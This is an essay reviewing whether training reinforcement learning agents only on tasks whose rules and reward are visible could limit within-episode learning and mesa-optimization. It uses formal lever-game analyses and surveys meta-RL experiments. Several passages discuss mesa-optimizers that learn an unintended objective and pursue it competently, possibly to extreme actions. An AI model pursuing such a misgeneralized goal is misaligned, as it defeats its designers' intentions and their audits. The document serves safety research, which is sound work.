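# Keeping training tasks fully revealed as a way to limit learned inner optimization

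## Revealed tasks, hidden tasks and learned optimizers

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and the training process adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Some researchers worry that this process could produce an agent that itself optimizes for a goal nobody chose. If agents learn to optimize because they have to work out what task they face, one precaution would be to train them only on tasks whose rules and reward are revealed to them from the start.

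For example, an agent might be trained in a maze with a central room and four dead ends opening off it, one of which holds the exit. Each time the maze restarts, the exit moves to a randomly chosen dead end. In one version, a bright mark on the screen shows where the exit is. In the other, the screen shows the walls and the agent's position, but the exit looks like any other dead end until the agent steps into it. In both versions, the agent gets a point for getting out, minus a small penalty for every step.

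An agent can solve the marked maze with the single habit of finding the mark and walking to it. In the unmarked maze, memory reduces the average number of tries from 4 to 2.5, because an agent that remembers which dead ends it has tried can avoid them. An agent without memory sees the same central room after every failure and can do no better than pick at random again.

Each run of the maze is an episode, and the task stays the same throughout it. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. A policy without memory uses only the current screen. A policy with memory can use all the observations, actions and rewards so far, for example through a recurrent neural network, which passes some of its internal activity from one step to the next. Once training ends, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Its activations, the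 temporary values it computes while running, change at every step, and a trained agent could use them to store the information that the north end is empty. Within-episode learning is improvement during an episode that comes from changes in the activations while the weights stay fixed.

Each version of the maze is a family of four tasks, one per exit. The usual formal description of such a family is the contextual Markov decision process, or contextual decision process for short. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* for problems where a hidden, unchanging parameter determines both how the environment behaves and the rewards it gives. Their example was a website that must adapt to visitors who differ in traits such as age, location and device, using only how each visitor behaves.

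*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a more general version. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context c from a set C with probability p(c), and c stays fixed throughout the episode. The context and the state s (here, the agent's position) together determine the reward and the effects of actions. An observation function φ determines how much of s and c the agent sees. A policy's score is its expected return, which is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over contexts weighted by p(c). The definition does not specify whether the agent sees c, which is what matters for the present question.

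A task is revealed if the agent can read its rules and reward off the first observation, o₁. Formally, there is a function g such that g(o₁) = c, at least for the parts of the context c that affect the rules or reward. A task is hidden if contexts with different rules or rewards can produce the same first observation, so the agent must infer from later events which context it is in. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same condition under the name full observability, and illustrates it with a four-room maze in which the agent's starting position, the goal and the doorways together determine the task.

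### Four things that "revealed" can mean

A task label can satisfy the formula g(o₁) = c and still be almost useless on new tasks. Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games, generates each level from a number called a seed, and the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 seeds and tests it on the full range. Printing the seed on the screen would formally reveal the context, but it would barely help the agent on a new level, because the only practical way to learn what seed 57 stands for is to train on the level it generates. The agent can use a task label to identify which of the tasks it already knows it is facing, but for little more than that.

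Rules that the agent can read from the scene or a text are more useful, since they can carry over to new tasks. But knowing the rules is different from knowing the reward. A self-driving car receives its goal, the destination, as an input, but it may have to infer the road's grip from how the car handles. Even the marked maze does not strictly reveal its reward, because nothing on the screen shows that reaching the mark is rewarded. The agent learned that connection in training and could have learned a slightly different one.

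Observing the full state of a robot's body can still leave part of the task hidden. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) discusses simulated robots that observe the position and velocity of each of their joints, while gravity or friction varies from one episode to the next. A single observation doesn't reveal the strength of gravity, because it includes velocities but not accelerations. A policy without memory cannot act optimally under both weak and strong gravity, because the same observation calls for different actions.

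Poker is the reverse case. Every player knows the rules, the ranking of hands and what the chips are worth, so it is a revealed task by the definition above, even though players cannot see each other's cards. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in a study of 44,000 hands, calls poker "the quintessential game of imperfect information". Memory and inference still help in poker, because a player who takes account of the early bets will play the later rounds better.

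One could object that the deal belongs to the context, because the shuffle fixes the order of the deck before the first bet and the order does not change until the hand is over. The formalism allows this. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that one could, in theory, rewrite any random environment as a deterministic one whose context is the random seed, but adopts the convention of not doing so. Irpan and Song also allow that the line between randomness inside a task and randomness between tasks may be subjective. If the deck counts as context, poker becomes a hidden task. This classification should not matter much to a designer who worries about what agents learn to do. The more important question is whether anything relevant to the decision is hidden from the agent, so a cautious version of the proposal would show the agent the state as well as the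 task.

Some designers now set these disclosures separately. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) start from a solved mathematical problem and have a language model wrap it as an interactive environment. The wrapper controls which parameters the agent sees at the start, which it must use turns to uncover, and which it cannot access. In one problem, the agent runs a stockroom and sees the stock on hand, the prices and a forecast, but not the table of actual demand. They compare problems in three forms: written out in full, interactive with the parameters shown, and interactive with the parameters withheld.

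Their aim is the opposite of the precaution under discussion. They build hidden tasks because training on them improves performance. A model's average score across five families of problems rose from 0.204 to 0.815, where 1 is the best possible result with full information. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests for the same ability, using new text games whose odd rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent keeps its experience across several plays of a game while its weights stay fixed, so in the terms used here the whole series is one long episode.

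### Learned optimizers

The vocabulary for this danger comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options, such as actions or plans, for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. The definition depends on a system's internal workings, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether the system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

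Training a neural network can involve optimizers at two levels. The base optimizer is the training process, such as gradient descent, that selects the network's weights. It selects them according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected return. If the trained network also searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally, it is a mesa-optimizer, and that internal objective is its mesa-objective.

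Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which keeps whichever one produces good scores on the training tasks. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as an agent that seeks doors, and the difference shows only when the doors are blue and something else is red. The agent may then use the skills it learned in training to pursue the wrong thing, and a powerful enough search could lead it to extreme actions far from what its designers intended.

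An agent can learn within an episode without being a mesa-optimizer, and it can be a mesa-optimizer without learning within an episode. In the unmarked maze, an agent could cross off dead ends by following a fixed set of if-then responses, without ever comparing options. An agent given the complete map of a large maze might compare hundreds of routes without learning anything about the task, because it already knew the task. Memory can help with both. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it favours mesa-optimization, since a model that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation. Memory is useful when tasks are hidden, but a designer could often leave it out when the agent can see the full task and state.

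### The argument for revealing tasks

The proposal has two precursors. The first is a short passage on task restriction in which Hubinger and colleagues suggest that keeping the training tasks of AI systems narrow might make mesa-optimizers less likely. They reason that in a sufficiently diverse environment, it becomes easier for the trained model to do its own optimizing than for training to prepare it for every case. They mention building many specialised AI services instead of a single general system as one way to keep tasks narrow. The second is a 2020 debate on an online alignment research forum about learning algorithms that emerge inside trained agents. Participants disagreed over whether such algorithms were mesa-optimization at all.

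Restricting tasks and revealing them are different measures. Restriction means training on fewer contexts, a subset C′ of C, with the probabilities p(c) scaled up so that they again sum to one. Revealing leaves C and p(c) alone and changes the observation function φ so that the agent sees c. A thousand different mazes with marked exits are fully revealed but hardly restricted, while two mazes that look alike but have unmarked exits in different places are tightly restricted but still hidden. The two measures have the same result only when a single context is left, because the agent then has no other task to tell it apart from. The 2019 reasoning about diversity therefore does not directly support revealing tasks, since a thousand mazes are just as diverse with their exits marked.

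The closest advice in the literature to revealing tasks concerns benchmark design rather than safety. Irpan and Song want benchmarks on which a single policy can be optimal for every task in the family, and they informally suggest that the policy should receive all the information it needs to predict the best action. One way to do this is to add the task's parameters to the observation, though they call this impractical. Another, in their view, is to give the policy a memory so that it can infer the parameters from experience. Either works for benchmark design, but someone worried about within-episode learning would want to reveal the parameters, because a policy that infers them from experience is learning within the episode.

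No paper appears to defend fully revealing tasks as a safeguard against mesa-optimizers, so the argument below is a reconstruction of what such a defence would need.

1. Hidden tasks reward within-episode learning.
2. Revealed tasks do not reward it.
3. What training does not reward will not form.
4. Within-episode learning is the inner optimization to fear.
5. The costs of training only on revealed tasks are bearable.

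If all five premises hold, a designer who worries about mesa-optimizers should prefer revealed tasks. Premise 1 establishes only that hidden tasks are a source of risk, so the claim that revealed tasks are safe depends on premises 2 to 4. Poker is a counterexample to premise 2 as worded, but the premise becomes plausible if the state is also visible. Premise 3 is a strong claim about training because it rules out abilities that arise as by-products of something else that training rewards.

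Premise 4 is that within-episode learning is a dangerous form of optimization and that no other route to a mesa-optimizer matters much. Even if the first claim is false, there is some reason to be uneasy about within-episode learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that auditing a model for high-stakes use is likely to be expensive, and that each update to the model would probably mean repeating the audit. An agent that learns within an episode changes its behaviour without an update, so the change would not trigger a new audit.

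As for premise 5, a designer can reveal only what the designer knows. A simulator can display the exact friction of a floor, but a real floor comes with no such reading. The same survey notes that robots trained in simulation may have this context in training but not in use, and a policy that relies on seeing it may then be of little help. The first problem is therefore an agent that cannot adapt to unfamiliar conditions. The second is an agent that, like the seeker of red things, has learned a wrong goal from fully revealed tasks and pursues it competently without any sign of failure.

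The theory of why a hidden task rewards learning comes next, because premises 1 and 2 are claims about which policies score best. Experiments on agents that learned to learn then test premises 1 and 3. Two discussions cover premise 4, one on whether learning during an episode counts as inner optimization and one on learned search in fully visible tasks. Premise 5 depends on how agents cope with conditions they did not meet in training and on the wrong goals they learn from visible tasks, so those topics follow. Language models come after that, because a prompt can state a task in full or leave the model to work it out, and all five premises are relevant to that difference.

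## Why a hidden task rewards learning during an episode

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. One gives 1 point per pull and the other gives nothing. The episode lasts ten pulls, and a coin toss beforehand decides which lever gives the points. *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) used this game to study agents with memory.

If a light marks the rewarded lever, the agent can earn all 10 points. Without the light, the first pull is a guess that earns half a point on average. Whether the guess is right or wrong, an agent with memory can use the result to choose the rewarded lever from then on and earn the other 9 points. It averages 9.5 points, as did Alver and Precup's trained agents. An agent without memory sees the same two levers at every pull. Whatever odds it gives the left lever, it picks the rewarded one half the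 time on average, so it earns 5 points.

Memory therefore adds 4.5 points when the task is hidden and none when the light reveals it, as premises 1 and 2 imply. Whether this holds for other tasks depends on what an agent must remember when the task is hidden.

### The belief state

The belief state, written b(c), is the set of probabilities that an ideal agent assigns to the possible tasks, given what it has observed so far. It starts at p(c), the frequency of each task in training, which for the levers is one half each. Suppose the agent then takes action a in state s, receives reward r and ends up in state s′. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

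b′(c) = b(c) · P(r, s′ | s, a, c) / Σₖ b(k) · P(r, s′ | s, a, k)

The numerator is the old probability of a task times the probability of the outcome under that task. The denominator sums this product over all tasks k, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent pulls the left lever and gets nothing. That outcome has probability 0 if the left lever gives the reward and 1 if the right lever does, so a single failure moves the belief from (½, ½) to (0, 1).

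The agent's policy does not appear in the formula, as Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*. The agent picks its actions without access to c, so given the same history, its action probabilities are the same under every task. Those probabilities are a common factor in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel.

The belief and the current state together are all that the best policy needs from the past. The environment's next response depends only on s, a and c. The agent doesn't know c, but it can average over its belief:

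P(r, s′ | history, a) = Σ_c b(c) · P(r, s′ | s, a, c)

Two histories that lead to the same state s and the same belief b therefore have the same futures with the same probabilities, and the same action is best after both. In an episode of fixed length, the time left also matters. This turns a problem with a hidden context into an ordinary decision problem whose state is the pair (s, b).

For the levers, the calculation takes two lines. Let V(n) be the most an agent can expect to earn with n pulls left. If it knows which lever pays, V(n) = n. If its belief is even, the next pull pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and settles the matter either way:

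V(n) = ½ · [1 + (n − 1)] + ½ · [0 + (n − 1)] = n − ½

With ten pulls, this gives 9.5 points. However long the episode lasts, an agent with memory loses half a point in total because it doesn't know the task at first, while an agent without memory loses half a point on every pull.

The learning that a hidden task rewards can be very simple. In the lever game, remembering one bit is enough. Because c stays fixed, each update only multiplies in new evidence, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, used this principle to build a memory that converts each step of experience into a list of numbers and keeps a running sum. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough list lets an agent represent the best policy for a contextual decision process. Keeping a running sum is very different from the deliberate search that people fear in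 a mesa-optimizer, which is a reason to doubt premise 4.

Premise 1 also has exceptions. An agent gains nothing by finding out which task it faces if the same action is best under every task, or if the episode ends before it can use the answer. In a lever game of T pulls, memory is worth (T − 1)/2 points, which is zero for a single pull. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found the same effect of episode length in a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards whose places changed between episodes. Agents trained on short episodes walked to the small reward again and again, while those trained on longer episodes learned to explore for the larger rewards.

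### When the first observation settles the task

If a task is revealed, the first observation o₁ has zero probability under every context except the true one, so Bayes' rule puts the whole belief on the true context. Later outcomes can't change this belief, because Bayes' rule keeps any context with zero probability at zero. The pair (s, b) then carries no more information than the pair (s, c), and an agent that sees both s and c at every step can act optimally without memory.

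*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If each observation contains everything that affects the next reward and the next state, a contextual decision process is equivalent to a single ordinary one in which the context only decides where the agent starts. For example, a thousand mazes with marked exits are equivalent to one large maze with a thousand starting positions. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places training one policy on many tasks in the field of multi-task reinforcement learning if the agent is told the task, and in meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn, if it isn't.

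Gathering information therefore also has no value in a revealed task. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation material if taking it away would lower the best score the agent can achieve. Here, the observation is the outcome of the first pull. Without the light, an agent that knows this outcome earns 1 on the second pull and an agent that doesn't earns ½, so the outcome is material. With the light, both earn 1, so it isn't. One can tell this from the causal structure alone, because once the agent knows which lever pays, the first outcome carries no further information about the second.

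The state must be visible as well as the task. Humplik and colleagues note that when the tasks themselves hide part of the state, the best policy may need more information from the past than a belief about the task provides. Poker is one such task.

The other condition is that the task must stay visible throughout the episode. If the light goes out after the first pull, the agent doesn't have to infer the task but still has to remember it. Hwang and colleagues test this kind of memory in a T-shaped maze, where the agent gets the goal's location at one spot and needs it at the end of a corridor of length 200 to 600. Revealing the task only at the start would therefore still reward memory, so a designer could not build the agent without it.

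### A cue that is usually right

In practice, the information an agent gets about its task is seldom perfect. A sensor may misreport the friction of a floor, or an instruction may be out of date. *Contextualize Me* (2022) allows for this by treating the visibility of the context separately from that of the state, so an agent can see the whole state but have only noisy information about the context.

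Suppose the light marks the lever that gives points with probability q and the other lever otherwise, and that the light doesn't move during the ten pulls. An agent that always follows the light earns 10 points when the light is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 10q. An agent that starts by following the light but switches levers after a failure earns 10 points when the light is right and 9 when it is wrong, for an average of 10q + 9(1 − q), or 9 + q. Adapting therefore earns an average of 9(1 − q) more points.

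| Chance that the light is right (q) | Follow blindly (10q) | Switch after a failure (9 + q) | Reward for adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At q = 0.5 the light carries no information, so the scores are those of the hidden task. At q = 0.95 the task is nearly revealed, yet switching still adds almost 5% to the blind follower's score. Even slight uncertainty about the task therefore rewards adapting. With T pulls, the reward for adapting is (T − 1)(1 − q), so it grows with the length of the episode. Over 1,000 pulls at q = 0.95, switching adds about 50 points.

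This result depends on the agent finding out that the light was wrong just by following it, without giving up a pull. Suppose instead that the machine awards points only at the end, but the agent may give up one pull to inspect a lever. Inspecting first earns 9 points for certain, and following the light without inspecting earns 10q on average, so inspecting is better only if q is below 0.9. At q = 0.95 the best policy is never to inspect, even though the light is sometimes wrong.

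Lange and Sprekeler analyse a noisier version of this trade-off. One lever always gives a reward of 0, and the other has an average reward that varies between episodes around −1, with further noise at each pull. They calculate how many times an agent should try the uncertain lever before settling on one of the two. The best number is zero if the average reward varies little between episodes, or if the noise is too large for the time available. A sharp threshold separates the conditions where learning is worthwhile from those where it is not.

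Weak pressure can also fail to produce adaptation even where adaptation is slightly better. Close to the threshold, on the side where learning is the better strategy, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights. Some never tried the uncertain lever, while others learned to explore. A designer who wants no adaptation would have to rely on chance to get a network that never explores.

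### Lack of incentive is not a prohibition

Suppose an agent trains with a perfect light, but after training someone wires the light backwards. An agent that always follows the light pulls the wrong lever ten times and earns 0. An agent that switches levers after a failure loses only the first pull and earns 9. Both policies earned 10 in every training episode, because the light was never wrong and the second agent never had to switch. More training with the perfect light would not distinguish them, nor would it rule out stranger policies, such as one that follows the light until the first failure and then stops pulling.

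Premise 3 requires more than this, because it holds that what training does not reward will not form. At q = 1, training does not reward adapting, but it does not penalize it either. Everitt and colleagues' definitions show where the inference fails. In their terms, a policy responds to a variable if forcing that variable to a different value would change the decision in some circumstance. A variable has a response incentive if *all* optimal policies respond to it. If there is no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, but others may still respond to it.

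The perfect light fits this definition. If someone forced the first pull to pay nothing, the blind follower would carry on as before, and the other agent would switch levers. Both policies are optimal but only one responds to the first outcome, so the outcome has no response incentive. Training could still produce an agent that responds to it. Premise 2 still holds as a claim about scores, but a designer can't use it to predict which of the equally good policies training will select.

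### What decides when reward does not

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when adapting does not improve a model's performance. Its models make predictions rather than take actions. Each model receives a few solved examples from a task and must then answer new questions from the same task. In one experiment, the tasks were sine curves of 20 different heights. The models learned to infer the height from the examples when they had to, but stopped using the examples when the input also included a label stating the height.

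The tests then used curves of new heights with randomly chosen labels, so the labels no longer revealed the task. One type of model, which keeps its weights fixed and summarises the examples in its activations, had an average squared error of about 0.9. This supports premise 3 as a tendency, because the ability to adapt did not form by itself when the task was revealed during training.

But Yin and colleagues could restore learning from the examples without hiding anything. A model that ignores the examples has to store the answers for every task in its weights, so they penalized the information held in the weights that take no part in adapting. The same type of model went back to using the examples, and its error fell to about 0.1, although the labels were still there in training. In a harder problem, judging the orientation of objects from images, they found that training could produce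 either a model that ignored the examples or one that used them, depending partly on chance in the starting weights and the noise in training.

Premise 3 arguably still holds if "reward" includes the penalty, since the penalty is part of what training rewards. But the designer would then have to account for every pressure that training exerts, including unintended ones, and not just the reward in the task. The type of penalty also matters. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights, did not solve the problem. It reduced the error on unfamiliar objects from 8.48 to 6.86, compared with 2.89 for the targeted penalty.

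A preference for simple policies could therefore either encourage or discourage learning during an episode. Following a light is about as simple as a policy can be, and adding a rule for failures makes it longer. But suppose the game showed one of 1,000 arbitrary symbols, each of which the designer had assigned to the left or the right lever. The symbol formally reveals the task, but a policy that uses it must store 1,000 assignments. A policy that ignores the symbols and switches levers after a failure stores no assignments and loses only half a point per episode. A strong enough preference for simple policies would select the one that learns. This is conjecture for reinforcement learning, where finding out about a task often means giving up reward, whereas Yin and colleagues' models received their examples without giving up anything.

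Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about search. A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a maze solver even if it only ever used a single maze. They also hypothesise that penalising running time has the opposite effect, because it favours answers worked out during training over answers computed on the spot. They add a conjecture, which they label speculative, that the smallest logic circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. None of this is established, and it concerns search rather than learning during an episode.

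Still, the lever game shows how penalties on computation could break a tie. Suppose the switching agent loses 0.01 points per episode for the extra step of checking for failure. With a perfect light, the blind follower now scores higher. But adapting gains an average of 9(1 − q) points per episode, so the switching agent scores higher once the light is wrong more than about once in 900 episodes. A small penalty would therefore work only if the designer could keep the disclosure almost free of errors.

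Adaptation could also come from shared weights, since the network that plays the lever game may use the same weights to play other games. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that a network's response to combinations of input and memory that did not occur in training depends on how it generalizes. If some of the other games reward switching after a failure, the habit might carry over to the levers. Humplik and colleagues relied on a different kind of transfer when they trained a simulated robot to visit tiles in a secret order. They showed it random parts of the order in training, so that it could learn useful movements, and none of the order in testing. This is a reason to expect skills to transfer between revealed and hidden tasks, but it does not show that adaptation forms when every training task is revealed.

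Even a network trained only on revealed tasks might go through a stage where adapting within an episode raises its score. Early in training, it has not yet learned what the light means. Suppose it follows the light correctly only 70% of the time and keeps to its choice within an episode. Switching after a failure would then gain it 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points per episode on average. This gain disappears as the network gets better at using the light, but nothing then pushes it to unlearn the switch. This too is conjecture, and it could be tested by reversing what the light indicates at intervals during training, without updating the weights on those episodes.

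Ortega and colleagues describe a further route, which they call spontaneous meta-learning. An agent with limited memory that predicts one endless stream of data must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before. Each time it does, the source of the data may be in a different state than before. The stretches between these returns therefore resemble separate tasks with a hidden context, although the designer supplied only one task. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers could not easily control what such an agent learns to do. Their argument depends on the agent being unable to see the source's state, so it would not apply if the agent were shown the full state, as in the cautious version of the proposal.

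The surest way for a designer to prevent learning during an episode is to remove the agent's memory. A policy that uses only the current screen must treat the eleventh visit to a screen exactly like the first, so it cannot switch levers in response to a failure, however it was trained. This holds only if the screen shows nothing about the past. If it displays the last lever pulled and the reward it gave, a policy with no memory of its own can still switch. Removing memory also means that if the light is ever wired backwards, the agent will keep following it.

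## Experiments on agents that learned to learn

The calculations for the lever game show which policies score best when the task is hidden, but training might not find those policies. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, independently tested this by training recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. At every step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed, along with any observations. Before each episode, the researchers drew a new task at random and cleared the network's activations. After training, they kept the weights fixed and gave the network new tasks from the same family, so any improvement during a test episode had to come from the activations.

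### Levers, pictures and mazes

Wang and colleagues began with a noisier version of the lever game. Each of two levers gave 1 point with its own probability, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 1 for each episode of 100 pulls. A single pull revealed little about a lever, so the agent had to weigh trying the less familiar lever against pulling the one that had rewarded it most often so far. After 20,000 training episodes, the network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems. It lost more than the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the best strategy for a similar but endless game in which later rewards count for less. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what training can achieve rather than its typical result.

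Duan and colleagues varied the number of levers and pulls. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 games.

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network does about as well as the Gittins index in the two shorter games but falls 25 points short in the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and this network scored as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

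Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow taught monkeys to choose between pairs of unfamiliar objects. Their agent saw two pictures that swapped sides at random. Choosing one earned a point, and choosing the other lost a point. The first choice had to be a guess, but from the second choice on, a successfully trained agent always picked the rewarded picture, even though it had never seen either picture in training. Only 43% of the training runs with the best settings reached this level.

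In Duan and colleagues' mazes, the agent saw the walls from its own position and had to find a target. It got two attempts at each maze and kept its activations between them, so both attempts belong to one episode. Successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

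These are small problems by current standards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, whose developers reported that it adapted on a human timescale in an open-ended space of tasks. Many researchers now call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, and some study it in language models.

### What the networks learned to do

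The procedure a network learns can be very different from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' games, one of ten levers pays 5 points and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh lever never pays more than 1 point, but the exact amount shows which lever pays 5. With five pulls, an agent that tries the ten levers one after another and stays with the 5-point lever if it finds it earns an average of 11 points. An agent that pulls the eleventh lever first earns about half a point from it and then 5 points on each remaining pull, for an average of 20.55. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh lever first, although its training algorithm contained no rule about giving up reward for information.

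This kind of specialisation can make an agent worse at other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, so that a failure on one lever was evidence for the other. These networks did better on such pairs than a network trained on unrelated levers, but did worse than it on unrelated levers. They had learned a procedure that relied on a regularity in their training tasks.

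*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) suggests that brains learn in a similar way. It proposes that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the front of the brain, and that the resulting network then learns quickly through its activity alone. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later evidence for this from an experiment by Hattori and colleagues, in which one region of the frontal cortex relied on network activity for learning within a session and on changes in connections for learning across sessions.

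Wang and Kurth-Nelson's best-known simulation uses the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish planning from habit. The agent chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to place 1 four times in five and otherwise to place 2, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward more often than the other, and the better place changes from time to time. Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in place 2, the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. An agent that repeats whatever was followed by reward will choose A again, while one that takes the layout into account will choose B, because B leads to place 2 more often.

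The trained networks behaved like the second agent, as people and rats usually do. This is striking because the training algorithm was model-free, meaning that it strengthened rewarded actions without building any model of how actions lead to places. But the behaviour doesn't prove that the network plans. A network could remember that place 2 is currently giving rewards and have a fixed habit of choosing B whenever it is. Wang and colleagues reported a similar result in the 2016 paper and suspected that their network worked in roughly this way. The later study looked at the influence of the previous five trials and found the same pattern as in rats. This rules out one explanation that doesn't involve planning, but probably not the fixed habit.

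### Removing the conditions one at a time

Wang and Kurth-Nelson name three conditions that together produce this kind of learning: a recurrent network whose inputs include its past actions and rewards, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks. A designer who wants to prevent this learning needs to know which of the conditions it depends on.

An agent needs memory to learn within an episode. The 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues describes a maze whose layout never changes but whose goal moves to a random alcove in each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 steps on later visits in the same episode. A network without memory, which received only the current image, never got faster.

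Information about past rewards also matters, but it need not come from a reward input. When Wang and colleagues removed this input from their lever games, the network did no better than chance, even when one lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Nothing else in those games showed whether a pull had succeeded. Wang and Kurth-Nelson point out that any signal closely tied to reward would work, such as the taste of juice for an animal. In a 2026 experiment with mazes, the agent received no reward input and saw only the nine squares around it, yet it learned the route. Reaching the goal sent it back to the start, so its surroundings could show that it had succeeded. A designer who hides the reward would therefore also have to hide its visible consequences.

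Networks seem able to learn to learn without being trained by reinforcement learning. In their imitation experiment, Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy another algorithm's choices, and the trained network could learn during an episode. The 2026 maze study used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour the changes that score well. These methods all favour networks that make good use of what has happened so far in the episode.

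There is less evidence on training with a single task. Alver and Precup cite an experiment in which a simulated ant, trained to walk forwards, could not adapt to walking backwards. They explain that its memory had never had to distinguish the two tasks. But in their own experiments, the network learned to tell apart the only two versions of a lever game, so restricting training to two hidden tasks would not be enough to prevent such learning.

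Even when all three conditions hold, learning may not appear. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a game in which the agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The potions' effects and the stones' values stay fixed for the ten rounds of an episode and change between episodes, with 167,424 possible combinations. An ideal agent that works out the rules as it plays scores 284.4 points, and one that knows them from the start scores 288.5. An agent that applies potions at random until a stone reaches its top value scores 145.7.

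The better of the two trained agents scored 156.2, so its improvement over the random agent was less than a tenth of the ideal agent's. It did no better in a simplified version that needed no vision or movement. A large reward for learning was therefore not enough to produce agents that learn, at least with the agents of 2021. This does not contradict Premise 1, which concerns what hidden tasks reward, not whether training on them succeeds.

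### When the agent is shown the task

Alver and Precup tested whether a network's memory holds a belief about the task by comparing the network with an agent that did not need such a belief. They cleared this agent's activations after every pull in the lever game, but told it which lever paid from the second pull on. It averaged 9.5 points, the same as the network with memory. The two agents also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end, where both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

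This supports premise 2, since an agent that was told the task performed no worse when its memory was cleared. It doesn't test premise 3, because that agent could not have adapted without memory. Testing premise 3 would require an agent that sees the task and also has a working memory.

*The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger, 2021) comes closer to that case. It used a simplified version of the picture task and gave each pair of objects a random code. At the end of an episode, the agent stored its activations under the code and could retrieve them if the pair came up again. The agent chose correctly on the first trial when the pair was familiar, but the code didn't help with a new pair, so it had to learn which object was correct by trying one.

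Their agents could therefore use a label when it helped and learn during the episode when it did not. But training included both situations and so rewarded both abilities, which leaves open what happens when the label is informative in every training episode. Like the seed numbers in Procgen, the codes also help only with tasks the agent has seen before.

The most direct test of premise 3 in reinforcement learning would be to train an agent with memory on tasks that are always revealed, then remove the label or make it wrong. Neither experiment does this. The closest substitute is the sine-curve experiment by Yin and colleagues, but their models only made predictions.

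The missing experiment would take little compute, since Wang and colleagues used a network with only 48 memory units for their lever games. Researchers could train one group of such networks with a light on the rewarded lever and another group without the light, then test both on the unlit game. They should also test the first group with the light on the wrong lever, because a missing light is an unfamiliar input, and a network might fail the unlit game for that reason even if it could adapt.

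### Inside the trained networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal agents on ten prediction tasks and four lever games, chosen to be simple enough that the best policy could be calculated exactly. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents. Ten networks with different starting weights also ended up behaving alike. Training can apparently find a way of adapting quite reliably when reward clearly favours it, whereas ties arise in revealed tasks.

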